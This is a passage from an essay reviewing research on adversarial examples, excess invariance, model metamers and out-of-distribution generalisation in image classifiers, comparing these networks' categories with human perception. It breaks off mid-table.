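"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the correct label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose two features both average 0.6, and an attack can lower the first by 0.1 and the second by 1.0. The first is still useful at 0.5, but the second falls to −0.4 and tends to point to the wrong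 label. Nothing in ordinary training favours the first feature, because the training images have not been attacked.

To test whether useful but non-robust features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they then picked a category at random, altered the image very slightly until the classifier put it in that category, and changed its label to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", and only the tiny alteration connected it with cats. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

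| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new network had learned something from the alterations that also helped with real photographs. The last row is the strongest evidence, because its labels consistently matched visible features with the wrong answer. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example, and a network that relied on visible features would then do worse than guessing on ordinary photographs. This answers an objection from Gabriel Goh, who found that a small part of the accuracy in the middle row could come from visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened.

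According to Buckner, Eric Wallace objected that the second network was simply copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but reply that only the non-robust features could have passed between the networks. That reply seems right, because the information was in the alterations, however it got there, and it worked on photographs that neither network had trained on.

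The result also helps explain why one adversarial example can fool several networks, since networks that learn from similar photographs tend to pick up similar faint patterns. But it doesn't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that a new network could not learn anything useful from about ordinary images, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test to the patterns themselves, and argues that they are less useful than ordinary features because a network can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

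The experiment supports premise 2 of the argument that classifiers abstract, that they learn to ignore irrelevant variation, but only if "irrelevant" means "no help in predicting the label". If it means "no effect on what the thing is", the faint patterns are irrelevant too, because a dog with a trace of "cat" pattern is still a dog, and the classifiers don't ignore them. The result also counts directly against premise 3, since these classifiers keep something that people do not.

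### Artefacts or knowledge

In 2020 Buckner returned to the errors he had earlier set aside. Critics treated the patterns as noise, and Ilyas and colleagues treated them as part of the data. Buckner thought both sides had overlooked the possibility that some were artefacts, which are regular patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world.

A pattern can predict something reliably and still mislead anyone who takes it at face value. When a train passes, its horn seems to drop in pitch, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the change in pitch to work out the train's speed. An example closer to machine learning comes from adding up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly. The sum overshoots near the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it.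 The overshoot is very useful for locating the jump, but it gives a misleading picture of the signal's value there.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", so we can't choose between them on the evidence alone. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice features worth tracking. Non-robust features are not among the ones we evolved to notice, but Quine also expected mature sciences to move beyond our natural sense of similarity.

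Some of the patterns may therefore carry real information that people miss. Similarly, many birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people. Buckner's more speculative example is the protein-folding network AlphaFold, which beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He suggests that it may have done so using scattered patterns that people cannot grasp.

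He proposes telling artefacts from knowledge by classifying the patterns and finding out which network designs produce each kind. For example, researchers traced the checkerboard marks in early image generators' pictures to one setting in one operation. He also suggests analysing the same data with very different methods, because a pattern that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. Adversarial examples carry over between networks, which is some evidence of this kind, but it is rather weak because networks with similar designs and training images could also share artefacts.

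This means that a mistaken "gibbon" label isn't enough to conclude that a classifier doesn't abstract, but it doesn't show that classifiers abstract as people do. A network that uses patterns we cannot see has different categories from ours, whether those patterns are artefacts or something real that the network has found.

### Whether people are affected too

Another reply is that people respond to the same patterns, but much more weakly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran the first careful test in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur at the edges of human vision, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. The changes were as large as 32 steps out of 255, so people could see them.

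The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check that the alterations hadn't simply spoiled the pictures, the researchers made a second set, turning each pattern of changes upside down before adding it. The changes in these pictures were just as large but hardly affected two networks the researchers had kept for testing. People also made fewer mistakes on this set than on the first altered set.

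In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the category the image had been altered towards more often than chance. Reduced picture quality would not explain this.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the rise in errors, compared with the upside-down control, at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also pointed out a weakness in that comparison, which is that an alteration fitted to a particular picture may cover the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers something else. When they gave people unlimited time, people still made more errors on the altered pictures (13.5% compared with 8.9%), so part of the original effect may have come from hiding the animal.

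Their own main experiments used changes of only 2 to 16 steps and set no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards a different category, and people had to choose the more cat-like one. In other rounds, the question was about the other category. People's answers changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture.

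With changes of 2 steps, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This difference from chance was statistically reliable but small, with a Cohen's d (the average effect divided by how much people vary) of about 0.18. A network that was not used to make the images chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

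The question about omelettes also has no sensible answer, and when two pictures are nearly identical, even a very faint cue can decide which one people choose. Alterations made with transformers tended to follow edges in the picture, and they influenced people more than those made with convolutional networks. People may therefore have responded to slight changes in contours, which they use anyway, rather than to the hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

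Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported much closer agreement between people and networks, but mostly on a different kind of image. Many of their images were abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet classifies as a bagel. The researchers asked people to guess the network's label. When choosing between two labels, people agreed with the network 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. With 48 labels, 88% still did better than chance.

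The last two figures are counts of people, not answers. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) recalculated the results as average agreement and ran new experiments.

| Task | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract images, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
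| Abstract images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Ten abstract images, four labels with similar features | 28.5% | 25% |

None of the 335 people who had 48 labels to choose from agreed with the network on even half of the images. The last row is from Dujmović and colleagues' own experiment, which used ten images. One contained a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share that feature. People did little better than guessing with alternatives like these, but agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. The network had been more than 99% confident with 1,000 labels available.

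People can therefore often use colour and rough shape to guess which label a network will give an image, without seeing the image as the network does. Zhou and Firestone's findings fit a distinction Buckner mentions between looking like a dog, as a cloud can, and appearing to be a dog. A classifier that can output only category labels cannot express this difference.

These comparisons favour people in one respect. Researchers develop every attack on a network whose weights are available, then try it on people. Nobody can calculate the most damaging change for a particular person's brain, so people might have blind spots that no experiment has found. The evidence does show that people mostly resist the changes that fool networks.

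### Adversarial training

If ordinary training doesn't discourage a network from using fragile patterns, developers can change the training. In adversarial training, the program attacks the current network at every step and trains it on the attacked images with their original labels. In symbols, it looks for weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(x + r, y), taken over all r with |rᵢ| ≤ ε,

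where L is the loss and y the correct label.

In the linear example, an attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. That sum is 10,000 × 0.05 = 500, so with ε = 0.01 the score shifts by 5. If a classifier instead has 100 weights of 0.5 and the rest are zero, the sum is 50 and the same attack shifts the score by only 0.5. Adversarial training therefore favours a few strong cues over thousands of faint ones. If the faint cues are also predictive, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, losing them can reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

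Goodfellow and colleagues' version of adversarial training reduced one network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network still assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Later versions use stronger attacks, built up in several small steps. Researchers now compare networks by robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack of a fixed size. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes the usual test, AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods.

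The table shows results for four of the stronger networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255. The results come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Type | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
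| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L still misclassifies more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right. It does far better than networks that fail on nearly every image, but people would hardly notice changes of this size.

Perfect robust accuracy is not always the right goal, though. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and they scored about 90%. The attacks had changed what the other 10% or so showed, so the original labels no longer fitted. A network that kept those labels would be ignoring a change that matters to people. The study also estimates that networks would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach the human level, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast chips of the time.

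### Images that robust classifiers disagree about

Resisting tiny changes might also make a classifier's categories more like ours. In an earlier study, Tal Golan and colleagues made images that an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one classified differently, and people's answers tended to match those of the adversarially trained network. In November 2026, Reznik, Golan and two others reported a harder test that compared the four networks in the table with one another.

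They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. For each pair of networks, they chose two of eight categories, such as lion and race car, and searched for a picture that one network would confidently call a lion and the other a race car. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search tried a batch of candidates and moved towards the most successful ones. They made three pictures for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories, 1,008 in all. The pictures contain object-like forms, but some are hard to describe.

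Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, choosing between the two categories without a time limit, and every picture received ten judgements. People were fairly consistent. A person's answer matched the majority of the other nine people who judged the same picture about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network.

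The average score had to be 50%, so it does not show that the networks failed to match people. When one network answers "lion" and the other "race car", anyone who answers "lion" agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Each pair's agreement therefore always adds up to 100%, and even a perfect network would lower its rivals' scores without raising the average. The design did not force the four scores to be nearly equal, however. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged as one of the networks did, that network scored about 86%. The real result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but not how close they all were.

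The better evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks, which the researchers tested on all 1,008 pictures but had not used to make them. On average, these networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Even the best network agreed with people just 73.2% of the time. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share one alternative way of sorting these pictures.

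The gap of 14 percentage points is probably larger than it would be on a neutral set of pictures. Nine of the 17 networks have the same basic design as Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L, and a network that tends to give the same answers as one of the original four will also make some of the same errors. The researchers had excluded the networks most closely related to those four, but the selection still put networks at a disadvantage. It did not disadvantage people, because the researchers could not search for pictures on which one person would disagree with another.

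Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more. This is only weak evidence that robustness makes no difference, because the group is small and contains no ordinary networks for comparison. Together with Golan's earlier result, the finding suggests that adversarial training brings classifiers somewhat closer to people, but further gains in robust accuracy may not bring them much closer.

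This is unsurprising, because adversarial training specifies the correct answer only within a small distance ε of each training photograph. Reznik and colleagues' pictures can lie well outside that range. People still mostly agree on what they see there, but the training gives a network no direct guidance about where the boundary between lions and race cars should be.

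## Large changes that classifiers ignore and people do not

Adversarial examples fool a classifier through changes that people can't see. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer to two images that people see as different in kind. This is excess invariance. If f is the classifier and h(x) is the label people give to an image x, it occurs whenever

f(x*) = f(x) but h(x*) ≠ h(x).

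Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a digit classifier that ignores large changes people would notice. Before classifying a picture, it turns every pixel below half brightness black and every other pixel white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.1 turns black even if its brightness is first raised by 0.39, so small changes rarely affect the answer.

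Suppose we add grey strokes, at a brightness of 0.45, that turn a bright white 1 into a 4. People can see the strokes and read a 4, but the classifier's first step deletes them, so it still labels the image a 1. It would have done better with less invariance. Buckner's definition of abstraction excludes this kind of invariance, because it counts only tolerance of variation that the task requires a system to overcome.

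### Replacing what a picture shows

An ordinary network discards information at many steps, which makes it hard to find out what it ignores. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, therefore built a network that discards nothing and can run backwards. It turns an image's 150,528 colour values into 150,528 other numbers. On ImageNet, 1,000 of these are the category scores, and the rest do not affect the answer. Its top answer was wrong for 29.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG-19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

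The researchers combined the network's 1,000 scores for one picture with the remaining numbers in its output for another, then ran the network backwards to get a new image. This image looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. They got a similar result from an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one picture's pixels until its scores closely matched another's.

Any network that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 must give many images the same scores, but it is surprising that these images can show completely different things. Each hybrid looks entirely different from the first picture but gets the same answer. It is also an ordinary adversarial example, because it looks much like the second picture and is classified wrongly. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same image can be an example of either failure, depending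 on which picture it is compared with.

They trace the problem to the usual training loss, which depends only on the scores and the labels. The information that an image x carries about its label y has two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s),

where s stands for the scores and n for the unused numbers. The last term is what the unused numbers add for someone who already knows the scores. Training increases the first term. Once the scores predict the labels well, the last term is close to zero and there is little left to gain.

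The unused numbers may still contain a second set of clues to the label, which add nothing only because they normally agree with the first set. In an experiment on digits, a new classifier that used only these numbers did better than the original. When the two sets of clues disagree in an image, the network classifies it by the set from which its scores are computed.

In an extreme test, the researchers added one pixel to each training digit, in a position that indicated its category. A ResNet made no errors on these pictures, but it had learned to ignore the digit itself, and it misclassified 73.8% of test digits that lacked the extra pixel.

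They also proposed a different loss. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, and the network is trained to make that classifier fail, which forces information about the label into the scores. Hybrids made with the retrained network changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. In the one-pixel test, the new loss reduced the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still very high for digits.

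### When resistance to small changes backfires

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, separated the two failures by limiting the size of the change. They looked for changes small enough for a robust classifier to ignore but large enough to alter what people see. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They argue that training a classifier to ignore all changes up to a fixed size can't prevent both failures:

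1. For each image, there is a smallest change that makes people see a different category. Call its size ε*.
2. Simple measures of size do not match human judgement, so some changes larger than ε* leave the category the same.
3. A classifier trained to resist only changes up to ε* may still be fooled by these larger, harmless changes.
4. A classifier that resists every change up to some size above ε* must keep the old label for an image that people now put in another category.

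Suppose we measure the size of a change by counting altered pixels. Turning the 3 into a 5 alters 20 pixels, while shifting the 3 sideways might alter 60. A classifier whose label stays the same under any change of up to 10 pixels may still mislabel the shifted 3. If the label stays the same under any change of up to 60 pixels, the classifier must also call the 5 a "3".

A measure of size that matched human judgement would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that it is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a measure could use it to label an image by finding the nearest labelled example.

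The argument shows that a fixed limit on the size of changes is a poor definition of what a classifier should ignore. It does not show that every classifier must fail in one of these ways, because in step 3 a classifier only "may" be fooled, and developers can deal with shifts separately by training on shifted pictures.

To test this on people, the researchers wrote a program that compares a digit with training digits from other categories, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then alters it to look more like the closest one. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the altered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

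When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, the program succeeded for 37 of 100 digits, while the hand-made alterations succeeded for 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21 digits. When it could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded for 55 digits and altered about 26 pixels on average. The table shows how often three classifiers gave the new label to the program's successful images.

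| Classifier | A few pixels, any amount | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The samples are small, but the robust classifiers did worse in every column. The ordinary network also missed many of the changes, so adversarial training seems to have made an existing fault worse. When the researchers trained networks with different limits, agreement with people fell as the limit rose. Even networks with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

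The most striking case is a network mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87% of the standard test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 altered digits, including the unsuccessful ones, it kept the original label 96% of the time and matched people's labels 63% of the time. On the hand-made digits, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the change has made that label wrong.

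Such networks can score well on ordinary tests because the digits in the standard collection are unusually tidy. They are centred and upright, so a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and it still works after changes of 0.4. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits makes such features less reliable, and it brought the robust networks closer to people. However, those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

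These experiments used only digits because no network resisted changes this large in photographs. The limit of 4/255 used for ImageNet in the previous section is about 0.016 of the brightness range. The researchers still expect the same trade-off in photographs once networks become robust enough, and they show that replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change a photograph as little, measured by straight-line distance between pixel values, as adding noise that people can't see.

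### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are mixtures of light that differ physically but look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. The later layers receive only that layer's output, so their responses match too, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer.

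The researchers made metamers from several layers of ten image networks, five trained on especially large collections, and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers generally looked like the original photographs and were easy to recognise. People recognised fewer metamers from deeper layers, and their accuracy for the last layers was close to chance, about 6%. Many of those last-layer images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern.

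Networks trained without labels also ignored large changes that people notice, so training with labels can't be the only cause. Texture bias can't be the only cause either, because training on stylised pictures, which is meant to reduce that bias, didn't help.

People saw a clear 5 in the altered digit that the robust network labelled "3", but they saw nothing recognisable in most late metamers. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, which explains why it gives such images a label, but not why its inner layers respond to noise as they do to a photograph.

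Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every version tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from late layers were harder to recognise than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Blurring responses before subsampling also made metamers from the middle layers easier to recognise, but it hardly helped with those from the last layers.

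Adversarial training reduced excess invariance here but increased it for digits. These results are compatible because the digit experiments compared only final labels, whereas a metamer has to match all of a layer's responses. A robust network can label both the 3 and the altered 5 as "3" while its inner layers still respond differently to them. Tramèr and colleagues make the same distinction, citing evidence that it is hard to find images that look different to people but get nearly the same scores from a robust network.

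Feather and colleagues also tested whether other networks could recognise each network's metamers. Metamers from the late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to other networks, while those from adversarially trained networks were recognised more often. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task.

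In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 families of networks, including vision transformers, that they had fitted to predict brain activity. They made each metamer to preserve the predictions of one family. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the average error was 0.087 within that family and 0.413 in the others. Some gap was inevitable because each metamer was fitted to only one family. The study did not test whether people could recognise the metamers.

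People might have private invariances too, but nobody can compute metamers for a human brain to check. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' private invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. The reduction shows that such invariances are at least partly avoidable, but it doesn't show whether people avoid them.

A related method changes a correctly labelled picture by at least a set amount while keeping the network's label the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, applied it to small pictures from CIFAR-10. With the largest changes, the network still gave every picture its original label, with almost complete confidence, but a separately trained network gave the original label to only 48.5% of them. Adversarial training did not prevent this. However, the second network is a weak substitute for people,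 and the study's test on people had only five participants.

### Searching for the limits of a category

Metamers stay close to a particular photograph in a network's internal representation. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) instead looked for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image but still produce a similar score for a category, such as "cup". Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, uses an image generator controlled by 4,096 numbers. Each round, it tries a batch of images, keeps those that best combine a large difference with a steady score, and varies them for the next round. It doesn't need gradients, so researchers could also apply it to living brain cells, whose wiring they can't inspect.

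The researchers can choose where to measure the difference. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, maximising the difference in pixel values mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it in a late layer changed the object's pose or the number of objects. A category score therefore changes little under some of the differences that people also ignore.

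Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank in the later layers. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best when the difference was in pixel values and got worse with depth, while for the ordinary network it improved with depth. This pattern may depend on the type of adversarial training. With another common type, images from later layers were as recognisable as those from earlier layers or more so, though this was measured using other networks instead of people. For a vision transformer, images that differed most in pixel values were the hardest to interpret.

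The generator had learned from natural images, so the search was unlikely to find the noise-like images that Feather and colleagues found. The scores were also not perfectly steady, falling by an average of 34% from the reference image's score in the main test on pixel values. The method therefore maps a category's approximate limits among fairly natural images.

### How many dimensions a category has

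Another approach is to measure the whole set of images that a network puts in a category. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's region for "cat" as all the points it labels "cat" with a probability of more than 90%. To sample this region, they start with random noise and adjust it until the probability passes 90%.

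They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i, the effective dimension is

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Three directions with a variance of 1 each give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

| Network and images | Possible dimensions | Photographs | Network's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
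| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| CLIP, a gibberish phrase | 150,528 | none exist | over 135,000 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave a dimension of about 20 for the CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose.

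Salvatore and colleagues think adversarial examples exist because these regions are so large. If the cat region extends in almost every direction, a picture of a dog can't be far from it. In a simplified model where the regions are ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random point to a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions. The squared distance between two random points is about 512.

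The comparison with people has a weakness, because the figure of 10 to 20 describes only photographs in a collection. People also recognise cats in drawings, faded prints and slightly noisy photographs. Since the noise can go in any direction, the full set of images that people would call a cat has, strictly speaking, 3,072 dimensions, just like the network's region.

The effective dimension is less sensitive to noise. Suppose the cat photographs vary in ten directions with a variance of 20 in each, which is roughly realistic for pictures of this size and gives an effective dimension of 10. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range raises it only to 10.8. Noise of 20% raises it to 26, or to 115 if the photographs also have half their normal contrast. Slight noise therefore doesn't undermine the comparison, but including badly degraded pictures could make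 the human figure much higher. It would probably still be far below 3,060, but it might not be far below the 250 of the most robust networks.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, show how researchers might directly measure people's responses to image changes. Their program alters a photograph and uses each answer from a participant to find the point at which the change becomes noticeable. They have varied nine features so far. The program measures when people notice a change, which takes a much smaller alteration than making a cat unrecognisable.

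The sampling method is also a problem, because the network's samples start as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small adjustment is enough to make the network classify the noise as "cat", the finished samples will still vary in nearly all of those directions. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mainly reflect how small the adjustment was. This would also help explain the link between dimension and robust accuracy. The noise has to change more before a robust network classifies it as "cat", so the samples end up with more in common. Dimension and robust accuracy would then partly measure the same thing, and their correlation could not show that one causes the other.

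The CLIP result is limited in a different way, because the regions measured leave out typical photographs of the things described. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and the researchers required a score of at least 0.6. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description, and noise scores about 0.25.

The exact ratio between human and network dimensions is therefore unreliable, but the noise-like samples are strong evidence without it. Ordinary networks confidently assign the label "cat" to an enormous variety of images in which people would see no cat, and a search starting from random noise can find such images. CLIP's region for a gibberish phrase was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom", so the size of these regions depends little on what the words mean. Most samples from the robust networks still looked like noise, but in the most robust CIFAR-10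 network shown, samples from the three categories with the fewest dimensions (deer at 80, dog at 133 and horse at 140) looked like the animals.

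## Images unlike the training data: whether learned invariances carry over

Premise 4 was that classifiers' invariances hold on new kinds of image, as people's do. We can think of a network's training images as draws from a probability distribution in which some kinds of image are common and others are rare or missing. An out-of-distribution image is of a rare or missing kind. A test of recognition should change only how the images look. If x is an image and y its label, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same, so a drawing of a chair still counts as "chair".

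Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on what the learner has seen. A sketch is new to a network trained only on photographs, but not to an adult or to a network trained on pictures from the web, which include many sketches. If all three recognise a sketched chair, only the network trained on photographs has carried an invariance over to a new kind of image.

### Noise that looks alike to people

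*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) tested people and three convolutional networks on photographs degraded in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. People had the same brief view and choice of 16 categories as in the cue-conflict experiments. The networks, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, did about as well as people when the pictures were grey or had false colours, and worse on everything else. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

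The researchers then trained new networks on degraded pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on it, but the training often didn't help with others. The most striking failure was between uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet networks trained on either one were close to chance on the other.

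Training on a variety of distortions didn't make networks reliable on a new one. Networks trained on eight distortions at once did well on all eight, but scored only 11 to 14% on the kind of noise left out of their training. Guessing would score about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

A network can reduce its loss on salt-and-pepper noise by learning to ignore black and white pixels and rely on the rest. This does not help when the noise has altered every pixel. This possible explanation shows how a network could become invariant to one kind of noise without learning anything about noise in general. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier account of some of the same experiments, suggests that networks treat noise as part of an object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. Seeing it as a layer would work for any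 kind of noise.

Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival parade. But they had no formal data on how well people cope with salt-and-pepper noise, and relied on informal comparisons.

### Larger training sets

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, and the results looked quite different from those of the 2018 study. Twelve sets used distortions from that study, and the other five contained sketches, silhouettes, outlines, stylised pictures and cue-conflict images.

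A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures averaged 55.9% accuracy. A vision transformer first trained on 14 million pictures averaged 73.3%, slightly better than people. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, reached 82.9%. The size of the training set made more difference than the architecture.

Other changes to training helped less. Networks trained without labels did about as well as those trained with them. Adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to these larger changes, and turning the pictures by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%.

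People again saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and the researchers accept that people might do better with more time, as they did with objects in unusual poses. So the best networks did better than people who had only a glance, but not necessarily better than people who can look for as long as they like.

### Whether people and networks fail on the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency, written κ (kappa):

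κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors were independent, their expected agreement would be pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are their accuracies.

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their actual agreement depends on how many of their 20 errors each fall on the same images.

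| Errors in common | Both right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1 |

If both observers recognise chairs by their outline, a picture with a damaged outline should be hard for both. Equal accuracy with a κ near zero therefore suggests that they rely on different features. A high κ doesn't prove that they use the same strategy, because different methods can produce the same answers, just as two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different steps.

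κ can also be low because people make random slips, which lower it even between two people who see things the same way. Unequal accuracy limits κ too. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, so even if a network of average accuracy failed on every silhouette that a typical person missed, κ could not exceed 0.56. The fair standard is therefore the κ between two people, which is far below 1.

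On the cue-conflict images, κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops that its designers had modelled on the brain's visual system. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. At least in this network, the loops did not produce more humanlike errors.

The larger study of 2021 averaged κ over all 17 sets of images.

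| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
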